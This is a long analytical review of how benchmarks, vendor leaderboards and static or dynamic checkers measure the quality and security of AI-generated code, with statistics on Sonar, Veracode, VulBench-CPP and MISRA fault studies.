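For claims about C++ tasks in general, more repeats add very little after the first few runs, while new tasks add a lot. Every repeat helps if the claim is only about these 26 tasks.

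Clustering may also affect some of Afrin and colleagues' results. They ran each task ten times at temperature zero, where repeated runs tend to be nearly identical, but their tests seem to treat every run as independent. They report a statistically significant difference between DeepSeek's 618 passes in 2,300 Python runs with English prompts and its 597 passes with Hindi prompts. Two tasks that went from passing to failing in all ten runs would account for almost the whole gap.

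#### Pairing

Giving both models the same tasks makes a comparison much more precise. Here is an invented example:

| Violations | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Model B | 1 | 8 | 27 | 12 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The counts range from 1 to 30, so if A and B had worked on different tasks, a gap of 2 between their means could easily have come from the choice of tasks. A and B worked on the same tasks, and B has fewer violations on each one.

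With 26 tasks, 20 runs and a correlation of 0.5, pairing (testing both models on the same tasks) could make the margin of error for the difference up to 4.6 times smaller than if each model had its own 26 tasks. The full reduction requires a hard task to add equally to both models' counts. But models have different weaknesses, and pairing can't remove the variation this causes. Between Öztop's two tasks, for example, Microsoft Copilot's count rose and Claude's fell.

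The simplest sound analysis is to average each model's runs on each task, subtract one model's average from the other's, and analyze the 26 differences, one per task. This accounts for both the pairing of the models by task and the clustering of runs within tasks.

### A checklist for published comparisons

Few of the 628 studies in Kadam's review matched the computing budget, reported variance or dealt with memorised tasks, so most comparisons will fall short on some of these points.

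- Did every model get the same prompt, in the same language? Did it ask for compliance, and with which edition of the standard?
- Does the study give the exact model versions, dates, temperature, reasoning effort and, for open models, quantisation?
- Did agents have the same tools and number of calls? Could any of them run the checker that produced the score?
- Which checker and version did the researchers use, and can you see the list of active rules?
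- Are there separate counts for each rule and severity, and does the order survive without the most frequent rule?
- If there is a weighted score or a letter grade, who chose the weights, and when?
- Can you find the violations per program, the density and the average length, for all programs and for correct ones?
- How many programs did each model lose because they didn't compile, and who repaired the others?
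- Could the tasks and their solutions have been in the training data?
- How many different tasks were there, and how many runs of each?
- Did the models work on the same tasks, and does the margin of error treat repeated runs of one task as a group?

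## What do the vendors' model rankings measure?

Most of the models in an academic comparison have successors by the time it is published. Two companies that sell checkers publish results more often. Sonar ranks models by their pass rate and by the density of SonarQube findings in their Java code. Veracode, which sells security scanners, reports how often a model completes a small programming task without a particular security flaw.

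### Most of the code has no tests

For its leaderboard, Sonar gives each model Java tasks from three benchmarks, with one attempt per task and the default or recommended settings. SonarQube then analyses all the code.

| Benchmark | Java tasks | Type of task | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexCodeEval | About 3,900 | Drawn from open-source projects | No |
| MBPP | About 400 | Basic programming | Yes |
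| HumanEval | About 160 | Short handwritten problems | Yes |

Sonar reports bugs, vulnerabilities and code smells per million lines of code (MLOC). The pass rate comes only from MBPP and HumanEval, so about seven in eight programs affect a model's quality figures but not its pass rate. Those programs probably make up a larger share of the lines, because MBPP and HumanEval ask for short programs.

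The correctness and quality columns therefore describe largely different code. Sonar has no test results for most of the programs behind the bug figure, so a pass rate of 82% and few bugs per MLOC don't show that a model writes clean, working programs. Some of the programs could be clean because they are incomplete. Sonar separately tracks tasks where the model gave no usable answer, but that doesn't identify a program with half its logic missing.

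Sonar's articles can obscure how few tasks the pass rate covers. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar describe a benchmark of 4,444 tasks and write that Sol "passes 81.99%" of it. Only about 560 of those tasks have tests, so Sol passed about 460. HumanEval and MBPP are also old, so models may have seen the answers in training.

### What five models can show

In their 2025 preprint, Sabra and colleagues at Sonar tested five models on 4,442 tasks from the same three benchmarks. They found "no direct correlation" between pass@1 and the number of issues in solutions that passed their tests. The table is based on their totals and lists the most accurate model first.

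| Model | Pass rate | Lines per program | Issues per program | Issues per KLOC | Issues per "passing task" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 1.63 | 19.5 | 2.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 1.48 | 22.8 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 1.23 | 26.1 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 1.16 | 26.2 | 1.89 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 0.88 | 32.5 | 1.45 |

These figures show a correlation between pass rate and issues, but its direction depends on whether the denominator is programs or lines of code. Going down the table, issues per program fall at every step and issues per KLOC rise at every step. The trends run in opposite directions because the more accurate models wrote longer programs. If pass rate and issue density were unrelated, five models would fall in perfect order, in either direction, only one time in 60.

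Sabra and colleagues calculated the last column by dividing each model's total issues by the product of its pass rate and 4,442. The total includes issues in programs that failed their tests or had none, so the column doesn't measure issues in passing solutions, despite its name. The denominator is also accurate only if each model solves ComplexCodeEval tasks as often as the easier ones.

Even with a better measure, five models would be too few to establish that no correlation exists. A correlation coefficient would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. The models also aren't independent, since two are successive versions of Claude and two are based on Llama.

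The preprint does support the narrower conclusion that a high pass rate doesn't guarantee clean code. SonarQube found hard-coded passwords in code from all five models, and 141 vulnerabilities in Claude Sonnet 4's code alone. Sabra and colleagues say their goal was to find shared weaknesses, not to rank models, and the data suit that goal better.

The test itself may have caused some of the issues. The rule against empty classes accounted for 661 of OpenCoder's 3,903 issues and 531 of GPT-4o's 5,476. A task taken from a larger project may refer to classes the model can't see, and the prompt asked for code that compiles, so a model may have added empty classes to stand in for the missing ones. In the real project, those classes would already exist.

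### GPT-5.6 on the leaderboard benchmark

Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar compared two variants of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, with GPT-5.5, all at medium reasoning effort. Sonar reran the same analysis on GPT-5.5's code, so changes to SonarQube's rules can't explain the differences. The last two rows are estimates, calculated by multiplying each density by the number of lines.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
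|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 78.66% | 81.99% | 79.96% |
| Lines of code | 702,720 | 750,198 | 617,132 |
| All issues per KLOC | 17.62 | 18.52 | 24.27 |
| Bugs per MLOC | 504 | 724 | 763 |
| Vulnerabilities per MLOC | 68 | 197 | 203 |
| Bugs (estimate) | 354 | 543 | 471 |
| Vulnerabilities (estimate) | 48 | 148 | 125 |

Terra's code has the highest density of bugs and vulnerabilities, but Sol's has the most in total because Sol wrote 22% more code than Terra for the same tasks.

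Some of the changes also rest on little evidence once densities are converted to counts. Sonar reports that blocker vulnerabilities, the most severe kind, fell from 18 per MLOC in GPT-5.5 to 9 in Sol. That is roughly 13 findings for GPT-5.5 and 7 for Sol, in 4,444 programs each. If the two models were equally likely to produce such findings, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. Sol's 3.3-point lead in pass rate is about 19 tasks, with one attempt per task.

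The increase in total vulnerabilities, from about 48 to 148, is much harder to attribute to chance. Most of it comes from two categories. Misconfigured cryptography rose from 17 to 67 per MLOC, and insecure handling of system resources rose from 1 to 60. The increase in resource-handling findings, from about one to 45, may come from a single repeated coding pattern.

Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar also call Sol's code easier to read than GPT-5.5's. Their evidence is that cognitive complexity, a SonarQube measure that rises with nesting and branching, was 143 per thousand lines of code for Sol and 151 for GPT-5.5. But Sol wrote more lines, so its total complexity was about 1% higher. It also used fewer functions, so its complexity per function was 13% higher. Someone who has to review all of Sol's code may not find it any easier to read than GPT-5.5's.

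### A reversal in older data

An older set of results, from the GPT-5.2 generation, shows two models changing places. Sarkar, in *New data on code quality*, compared them on how often their code broke SonarQube's rules on good design:

| | GPT-5.2 High | Opus 4.5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Design violations per MLOC | 2,293 | 2,494 |
| Lines of code | 974,379 | 639,465 |
| Design violations (estimate) | 2,234 | 1,595 |

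GPT-5.2 High ranks ahead of Opus by density, with 8% fewer violations per line, but it has 40% more violations in total. It also solved fewer of the tested tasks (80.66%, against 83.62% for Opus). For a company that wants a fixed list of features built, Opus would probably leave fewer design violations to fix.

Not every ranking reverses when densities are converted to total findings. GPT-5.2 High had 16 blocker vulnerabilities per million lines of code and Opus had 44. Those densities correspond to about 16 and 28 findings, so GPT-5.2 High stays ahead. Readers can check this wherever Sonar publishes line counts.

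### Eighty chances to write a security flaw

Veracode's score is a share of tasks, so a model can't improve it by padding its code. Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the method. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws:

- SQL injection, where user input can change a database command
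- cross-site scripting (XSS), where user input can run as code on a web page
- log injection, where user input can forge entries in a log
- weak cryptography

Each task is a function with a gap and a comment that describes the missing code. The prompt doesn't mention security. In Veracode's example, the model has to fetch a user's record from a database. It could fill the gap in either of these ways:

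```python
# Fails: the input becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)

# Passes: the database treats the input only as a value
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

With the first version, someone who enters `1 OR 1=1` gets every user's record.

A model passes a task if its code compiles and Veracode's scanner does not find the flaw the task targets. The security score excludes code that doesn't compile. Veracode chose flaws that it believes its scanner detects accurately, so it did not review the results by hand.

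A pass doesn't mean that the code works or has no other flaws. Incomplete code can also pass, but Veracode checked a small sample and found this extremely rare.

The four flaws also explain why so many models score about 50%. In July 2026, models avoided weak cryptography 87% of the time and SQL injection 83%, but XSS only 15% and log injection 12%. A model that always avoided the first two and never avoided the other two would score exactly 50%. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), six of the 11 models scored between 50 and 53%. Models that score higher do so mostly by avoiding XSS and log injection more often.

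Veracode acknowledges that, for flaws of this kind, a model may not be able to determine which variables contain user input. A model could pass the test by cleaning every variable, but in a real application this might garble text that another function had already cleaned.

### Did security improve in 2026?

In its October 2026 results, Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain" since its tests began. The average pass rate had reached 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place with 73%.

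| Edition | Models | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 100 | 55% |
| October 2025 | 20 | 57% (calculated from the listed scores) |
| Spring 2026 | Over 150 to date | 55% |
| July 2026 | 11 | 56% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 62% |

Each edition covers a different set of models, so the average can rise without any model improving. But this matters less if we only want to know whether newer models write safer code.

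The gain at the top is smaller than the announcement suggests. The announcement compares the 73% with a "previous high of 68%", GPT-5.5's score from July, but Veracode had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), Veracode's infographic for the July edition, also gives 72% as the previous year's best score. With 80 tasks, 58 passes would be 72.5%, so 72% and 73% could be the same result rounded in different directions.

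Individual scores are uncertain by roughly 8 to 10 points either way if we treat the 80 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. GPT-5 scored 70% in October 2025, but its successors, GPT-5.1 and 5.2, fell back to near GPT-4.1's earlier score of 59% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

#### An average that doesn't add up

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, checked the arithmetic in the October results. The 18 models' scores average 62%, but the pass rates for the four flaws average 50.4%. If each flaw still had 20 tasks and nearly all the code compiled, the two averages should be almost equal. Vonk suggested that Veracode might weight the tasks differently, but found no explanation of how.

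Another possibility is that the results for each flaw include all the models Veracode has ever tested, while the headline covers only the latest 18. Suppose there were 160 earlier models, which fits the spring and July totals. We can then work out how the 18 must have scored to move the averages as they did:

| Flaw | July average | October average | Implied score of the 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
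| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% | 91% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% | 90% |
| XSS | 15% | 18% | 45% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% | 18% |
| Mean of the four | 49% | 50% | 61% |

The implied mean of 61% is close to the published 62%. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the July figures are rounded, which could shift each implied score by about five points, and some of the 18 models may also have been in earlier editions. But if the explanation is right, the latest models avoid XSS about three times as often as earlier ones did, and the published rise of three points greatly understates their progress. Veracode could settle this by publishing the 18 models' results separately for each flaw.

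The improvement is mostly in XSS. Vonk explains that the usual fix for XSS is a familiar pattern, such as a function that inserts text into a page without running it. Avoiding log injection may require following user input through several functions.

### The same model under both tests

Sonar and Veracode both tested GPT-5.5. Sonar's vulnerability density implies about 48 vulnerabilities in 4,444 Java programs, so at most about 1% of the programs had one. Veracode found a flaw in 32% of its tasks.

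The scanners and languages differ, but the choice of tasks is probably the main reason for the gap. Every Veracode task gives the model an opportunity to introduce a specific flaw, while many of Sonar's tasks involve no database, web page or log. Veracode's results can be used to compare how models handle these four situations, but not to estimate how common flaws are in everyday code. So Veracode goes too far in its spring update when it says that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities.

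### Commercial interests and reproducibility

Both companies profit if customers conclude that they need to check model-written code. Sabra and colleagues recommend static analysis as a safeguard, and Veracode, according to Vonk, concludes that a mid-tier model with its scanner beats a top model without one. The advice may well be right. The companies' financial interest in it seems more likely to influence their choice of tasks and headlines than the order of the models, since neither company needs a particular model to win.

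Sonar also has an interest in the rankings because the makers of the ranked models could buy its data. Sonar's *LLM leaderboard for code quality, complexity & security* calls the evaluation "independent" but invites readers to license the company's training and benchmark data. Training on code that satisfies SonarQube might raise a model's rank more than it improves the code the model writes. The offer isn't evidence that this has happened, but Sonar should state which of the ranked models, if any, used its data.

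An outsider could repeat much of Sonar's test, because the three benchmarks are public and Sabra and colleagues specify the default Java rule set, which has about 550 rules. They say every model got identical prompts, but their method section doesn't quote the prompts. Sonar's *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025) describes the analysis framework as proprietary and based on SonarQube Enterprise, a paid edition. The leaderboard page also mentions proprietary benchmarks, although Sonar's description of the method lists only the three public ones.

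Veracode describes its test in enough detail for another team to write 80 similar tasks, but reproducing the scores would require the original tasks and Veracode's commercial scanner. The team could run a different scanner on its own tasks to see whether the same models score highest. If it also had the programs that the models generated for Sonar and Veracode, it could test whether either ranking depends on the company's own checker.

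## Do the findings point to real faults?

Sonar and Veracode assume in their rankings that a finding usually marks a real problem. Testing that assumption requires evidence from outside the checker, such as runtime errors, vulnerabilities confirmed by experts, or faults that developers later fixed. Most of this evidence suggests that the total number of findings is a poor measure of faults, though a few individual rules are better indicators.

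### The same C++ programs under four kinds of check

The most direct test for model-written C++ is VulBench-CPP, the benchmark behind *The Illusion of Safety*. It has 8,918 programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B each generated three programs per task, of which 7,223 were usable. The other 1,695 are accepted human solutions, up to two per task.

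They ran the contest's public tests where a task had any, and then used three other kinds of tool:

- Two static checkers, clang-tidy and Cppcheck (an open-source tool for C and C++).
- Sanitizers, which are compiler options that make a program report memory errors or undefined behaviour while it runs. Their reports are almost always right, but they cover only the inputs in the tests.
- ESBMC, a bounded model checker. It translates the program into a logical formula, and a solver searches for any input that would cause an error. To keep the search finite, it follows each loop only a fixed number of times (ten in this study).

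The table shows the share of programs with at least one finding. The sanitizer row covers programs that compiled, and the ESBMC row covers programs for which ESBMC reached a verdict. The clang-tidy row leaves out style warnings, which nearly every program had.

| | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | All models | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck | 45.6% | 33.7% | 36.5% | 38.3% | 45.1% |
| clang-tidy | 27.7% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
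| Sanitizers | 8.6% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC | 52.2% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The static checkers flagged model code no more often than human code, and clang-tidy flagged it about half as often. But the sanitizers were 3.6 times as likely to catch an error in a model program as in a human one. Integer overflow was about eight times as common in model code, and reads or writes past the end of a heap buffer were about ten times as common.

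Most of Cppcheck's findings were about code quality, such as a value assigned to a variable but never used. An increase of one standard deviation in program length multiplied the odds of a finding by about six. Among programs of equal length, model code had lower odds of a finding than human code.

#### Most of the faulty programs also failed their tests

The gap in sanitizer errors partly reflects a difference in correctness. Before any adjustment, the odds of a sanitizer error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of none) are about 4 times as high for model code. They are 2.15 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.52 to 3.03, in a regression that groups programs by task and adjusts for the share of tests each program passed.

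Of the 614 model programs with a sanitizer error, only 14 passed all their tests, so running the tests first would have ruled out the other 600. Among programs that passed all their tests, human programs had errors more often than model programs (3.6% versus 1.8%), the reverse of the overall result.

The researchers warn against relying on that reversal, because only 19% of the model programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human programs. The model programs that passed probably solved easier tasks. The study therefore gives little reason to think that tested model code is more dangerous than tested human code, but it doesn't show that the model code is safer. It also shows that static findings could not replace running the programs.

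#### One header line

ESBMC gave the opposite result from the sanitizers. Among the programs it could decide, model code had lower odds of a violation than human code (odds ratio 0.75, interval 0.61 to 0.92). This result is weak because ESBMC could decide only 40% of the programs.

At first, ESBMC could read barely a tenth of the human programs. Contest programmers often begin with `#include <bits/stdc++.h>`, which brings in the whole standard library. This line conflicts with ESBMC's own versions of the standard headers, so ESBMC can't process the file. The line was in 84% of the human programs and none of Gemma's. The researchers replaced it with ordinary headers and made two other small edits, which raised the share of human programs with a verdict from 7% to 59%. Without those edits, they would have compared the models' programs with a small and unusual group of human programs.

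ESBMC also checks inputs that the task rules out. One Gemma program reads a number `n` and computes `n - 1`, which overflows if `n` is the lowest possible integer, a value the contest would never supply. In 61% of the programs where ESBMC found a violation, the violation was an integer overflow, and many of these may be harmless in the same way. In another Gemma program, a counter overflows after more than two billion passes through a loop. The sanitizers detected this on three of the eight tests, but ESBMC checked only the first ten passes and reported no violation.

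#### What an overlap of 0.07 means

To measure agreement, the researchers divided the number of programs that both the sanitizers and ESBMC flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged:

```text
overlap = both / (sanitizers + ESBMC − both)
        = 120 / (657 + 1,280 − 120)
        = 0.07
```

A score of 1 would mean that the two tools flagged exactly the same programs. Because ESBMC flagged almost twice as many programs as the other tool, the highest possible score was 0.51. Two tools that flagged these numbers of programs at random would score about 0.10.

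Much of the low score comes from programs that ESBMC couldn't decide, but the agreement is no better without them. ESBMC was no more likely to find a violation in programs where a sanitizer had confirmed a runtime error (55%) than in programs without a sanitizer error (60%).

The study doesn't report this overlap for Cppcheck or clang-tidy, although it would be the most direct evidence of whether their findings point to real faults. Static findings don't separate model code from human code, but we don't know whether a program with a static finding is more likely to fail at runtime than one without. The researchers released a table with one row per program and one column per tool, so this would be fairly easy to work out.

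The three models are also far behind current ones, and contest programs are short and never maintained. But a similar split has appeared in newer production code. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-written C++ at Google had 6% fewer static findings about correctness and safety per line than human code, while sanitizer findings were about 1.3 times as common. The sanitizer figure is not adjusted for the size of the changes, and the model-written changes were larger.

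### What checkers miss and where they disagree

Two security checkers can produce very different results on the same code. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023) reports that Bandit flagged 28 to 46% of model-written Python programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1 to 17%. The CodeQL range looks too narrow, because the paper's results table includes CodeQL figures as high as 32.2%. In all six comparisons in that table, Bandit flagged 1.4 to 4.2 times as many programs as CodeQL.

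Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, found a much larger gap in patches for open-source Python projects:

| New findings | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3's patches | 1,383 | 62 |
| Developers' patches | 1,055 | 41 |

Bandit and CodeQL both found more problems in Llama's patches than in the developers', although Bandit reported over 20 times as many as CodeQL. Neither tool's count can serve as the true number of vulnerabilities. For GPT-5.4 nano's patches, Bandit reported 59 new findings, a third tool called Semgrep reported 12, and CodeQL reported none.

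Part of the gap comes from what each tool requires before issuing a warning. Bandit warns about any call to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. CodeQL's check for the same weakness warns only if it finds a route by which a user's input could reach the call. Bandit therefore produces more false alarms, while CodeQL misses cases where it can't trace the route.

Kadam collected results from several studies that tested checkers on confirmed vulnerabilities. CodeQL found 27 of 120 manually validated Java vulnerabilities, or 23%. In a study of C and C++ commits that had introduced real vulnerabilities, a single checker warned about 52% of the commits, but at least 76% of the warnings were irrelevant to the vulnerability. Another 22% of the commits went undetected, presumably by any of the tools tested. A comparison of 15 security checkers also found low detection rates.

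A detector's published accuracy can depend on who measured it. CyberSecEval's developers checked their security benchmark's detector by hand and reported that it found 79% of the vulnerable code. When another team later ran it on 1,916 of the benchmark's vulnerable samples, it flagged 562, or 29%. Kadam notes that the second team used extracted snippets and that neither test was an independent audit.

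A checker that misses three quarters of all vulnerabilities could still rank models correctly if it missed the same share for each, but models make different kinds of mistakes, and a checker finds some kinds more often than others. Suppose models A and B each leave 100 vulnerabilities in their code, and the checker finds 60 of A's but only 10 of B's because they are of different kinds. A ranking based on these findings would show B as more secure, even though both models left the same number of vulnerabilities.

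### Do MISRA violations predict faults?

The best evidence about individual MISRA rules is older than language models. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, Boogerd and Moonen (2008) studied software from the chip maker NXP for a small card that let phones receive television. The developers had not followed a coding standard, so their code contained many violations.

Boogerd and Moonen ran a MISRA C:2004 checker on 214 versions of the code and followed each violation through the project's history. A violation counted as a hit if developers later changed or deleted its line to fix a reported fault. About 17% of all lines were part of such a fix at some point, so a tool that flagged lines at random would have a hit rate of about 17%.

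Overall, the violations did worse than that. Boogerd and Moonen sorted the rules into three groups, which had hit rates of 3, 4 and 7%. Of the 72 rules with any violations, 29 had no hits, and nine beat the random tool by a margin they considered significant.

The count of nine rules is probably still too high. Four of them had just two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random would include at least one hit about 31% of the time, so these results are not evidence that the four rules work. With 72 rules tested, three or four could also pass a 5% test by luck. The clearest success was Rule 14.2, which forbids statements that do nothing. It had about 67 hits, compared with 44 expected by chance. This result makes sense because a statement such as `x == 3;` is often a mistyped `x = 3;`.

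Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the work on a larger NXP television component. This time, 10 of 88 rules did better than chance, and half had no hits. They say only Rule 8.1 succeeded in both projects, though Rule 12.13 is also on both lists.

The table gives violation counts and hit rates for some of the successful rules and for several rules similar to those that models often break. The second project's figures cover only files that changed during the study. An asterisk marks a result that Boogerd and Moonen considered better than chance.

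| MISRA C:2004 rule | Phone TV card | TV component |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1: declare functions before calling them | 56, 27%* | 35, 14%* |
| 12.13: don't mix `++` with other operators | 36, 28%* | 15, 27%* |
| 14.2: no statements without effect | 258, 26%* | 770, 2% |
| 12.7: no bitwise operations on signed values | 91, 24%* | 734, 6% |
| 10.1: no risky implicit integer conversions | 516, 11% | about 1,000, 15%* |
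| 10.6: put `U` on unsigned constants | 374, 2% | 64, 11%* |
| 9.1: set variables before reading them | 15, 27% | 23, 0% |
| 6.3: use integer types with a stated size | about 1,000, 8% | 824, 4% |
| 16.10: check returned error codes | about 1,000, 3% | about 2,000, 4% |
| 16.7: use `const` for unmodified pointer data | 176, 6% | 381, 2% |
| 8.10: keep functions private to a file if possible | 91, 1% | 69, 1% |
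| 14.7: only one exit per function | 402, 2% | 50, 0% |

Early returns, built-in integer names, missing `const` and needlessly visible functions made up much of the totals in the studies by Umer and Öztop. In both NXP projects, violations of the corresponding rules rarely coincided with a fault. Integer conversions are a partial exception, and an architect on the television project also named them as a likely cause of known faults. The team was already correcting them. So I would take Umer's conversion findings more seriously than Öztop's early returns, even though most of the conversions we can inspect in Umer's programs were harmless.

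Most of the violations in the television component, about 183,000, were of Rule 2.2, which bans comments that begin with `//`. Only 755 of these violations were on lines that developers later changed to fix a fault.

Violation density was no better at indicating faults. In the television component, neither releases nor files with a higher density were more prone to faults. Even when Boogerd and Moonen used only the ten successful rules and left out files with no violations of them, density explained 5% of the variation in the files' fault rankings in the first release and 11% in a later one.

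The hit rates are only a rough measure of the rules' value. If a fix only adds a missing check, a violation on the line next to it doesn't count as a hit. Faults that nobody reported don't count either. A hit doesn't prove that the violation caused the fault. The results come from two projects at one company, with rules from 2004 and human-written code. The lists of useful rules differed so much between those two projects that they probably won't transfer to model-written code unchanged.

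Boogerd and Moonen advise teams to start with a small set of rules and add others that turn out to predict faults in their own code. *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) applies the same idea to three industrial cases, using past faults to decide which violations to fix first. A team that uses a coding model could do this too, if it records which code the model wrote and which lines later needed fixes.

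### Which problems in AI-written code could a checker see?

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected problems that developers blamed on AI. They read commits with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", searched shared ChatGPT conversations for apologies, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. After discarding false matches, they had 230 commits, 453 conversation exchanges and 185 interview passages. They sorted the problems into 87 types.

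The largest category, with 39% of the cases, is functional correctness, where the program does the wrong thing. The taxonomy doesn't say which types a static checker could detect, but the descriptions allow a rough sorting of the 27 types in this category:

| Could a checker detect it? | Types | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 6 | 32 | Unset variables, missing error handling |
| Sometimes | 3 | 54 | Unhandled edge cases, arithmetic errors |
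| Rarely | 18 | 268 | Wrong algorithm, missing feature, wrong library function |

About three quarters of the cases are in the last row. In one, Copilot updated a script so that it downloaded a newer version of OpenSSL, a cryptography library, and changed the hash used to verify the download. The new hash was invalid, so the script would have rejected the correct file. But the hash was a legal string, so a rule about the form of the code would not have flagged it. In another case, a program sorted a poll's options alphabetically, although nobody had asked for that.

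Another quarter of the cases are build, compilation and static errors. The most common, with 68 cases, is a call to a function or attribute that doesn't exist. A C++ compiler reports most of these, so a separate checker adds little. In Python, such a call may go unnoticed until the program reaches it, so Pylint or a type checker is more useful.

Maintainability and readability problems account for 12%. Checkers can find some of them, such as unexplained numbers, bad formatting and copied code. Half of the people interviewed complained about duplication, but some duplication is hard to detect, such as when a model writes a new version of a component that already exists in the project under another name.

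These figures probably understate what checkers can contribute, because the taxonomy includes only problems that somebody noticed. None of its eight main categories is about security, although Veracode's scanner found flaws in over a third of its tasks. A program with an injection flaw works normally until someone attacks it, so its developer may never mention the flaw in a commit message. Developers who run a checker may also fix its findings before committing the code, which keeps those problems out of the data.

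### Prevention, readability and review

Coding standards have other purposes besides finding present bugs. Many rules are there to prevent a mistake that somebody might make later. Here is an example in C:

```c
if (sensor_failed)
    stop_motor();
```

This code works, but MISRA requires braces around the second line. Without them, if a programmer adds `sound_alarm();` underneath with the same indentation, the alarm will sound whether or not the sensor has failed. A study that looks for faults in the current version would count the warning about missing braces as a false positive.

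Some rules also make code easier to check. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system* compares how MISRA C and CERT C handle the same hazard. CERT C tells programmers to be aware of it, while MISRA bans the construct that causes it. The ban is less flexible, but a tool can enforce it, whereas no tool can measure awareness. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard*, add that a restricted form of C lets more projects use formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically. (All three work for BUGSENG, which sells a MISRA checker.)

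VulBench-CPP provides some evidence for this. One of the small edits that helped ESBMC was to add braces around the bodies of certain loops, which MISRA C++ requires. That edit alone raised the share of Qwen's programs with a verdict from 28% to 34%. The missing braces had caused no faults, but they had prevented ESBMC from checking some of the programs for faults.

I think this is a good reason to use coding standards, but it changes what we can infer from a violation count. If the rules mostly prevent future mistakes, we should test them by whether compliant code is easier to review and whether people introduce fewer faults when they change it. The NXP studies weren't designed to test this. Each covered less than a year, and 83% of the files in the television component never changed, so there was little opportunity to see whether rules about safe editing helped. The benefit also depends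 on how long the code will be used. It could be large for a brake controller that a team maintains for twenty years, but it is close to zero for a script that someone runs once and deletes.

Boogerd and Moonen warn that enforcing all of MISRA might have made NXP's software less reliable, because any change to working code can introduce a fault. They cite an older study in which about 15% of changes did. At that rate, correcting violations would have done more harm than good for 61 of the 72 rules in their first project. The rate may be too high for edits as simple as adding a `U` to a constant. The risk also applies only to existing code, so a model that follows the rules in its first draft avoids it.

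## How does model code compare with human code on the same checks?

Whether 100 findings per thousand lines is a high rate for a model depends on the rate for human code under the same checker. Researchers make this comparison in two ways. Some give a model a task that a person has already done and check both solutions. Others study real repositories and measure how the findings change when AI tools contribute code.

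### One function, four authors

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, compares 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 open-source repositories with versions written by three models. The models received each function's docstring (a short description of what it does) and its first line, which contains the name and parameters. They were DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and an OpenAI model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

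Pylint checked the Python code, PMD checked the Java and clang-tidy checked the C, all without rules on style or documentation. Semgrep looked for security weaknesses in all three languages. The densities in the table are approximate, calculated from the published totals and average lengths.

| | Lines per function | Findings per 100 functions | Findings per KLOC | Functions with a security finding |
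|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Python:** human | 12.8 | 150 | 118 | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8 | 65 | 95 | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 5.7 | 112 | 198 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.2 | 202 | 279 | 5.7% |
| **Java:** human | 14.1 | 91 | 65 | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.0 | 73 | 81 | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7.6 | 109 | 144 | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.8 | 56 | 81 | 6.1% |
| **C:** human | 26.4 | 80 | 30 | 8.9% |
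| gpt-oss-20B | 14.5 | 68 | 47 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7.1 | 99 | 141 | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.5 | 85 | 68 | 6.7% |

Human code has more findings per function than model code in five of the nine comparisons, but fewer per line in eight. Improta and colleagues write that AI code has substantially more defects in Python and Java, but the model's total is lower than the human total in four of the six comparisons in those languages.

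Findings per function are the fairer measure only if both functions do the whole job, and nobody tested whether they do. Many of the models' functions were probably incomplete. Pylint reported about 213,000 unused parameters in Qwen's code and 27,000 in the human code, although both versions had the same parameters. It also reported 31,000 needless uses of `pass`, a statement Python programmers often put in a function they haven't written yet. The researchers suspect the models left out error handling and edge cases, which would reduce the number of findings in their code.

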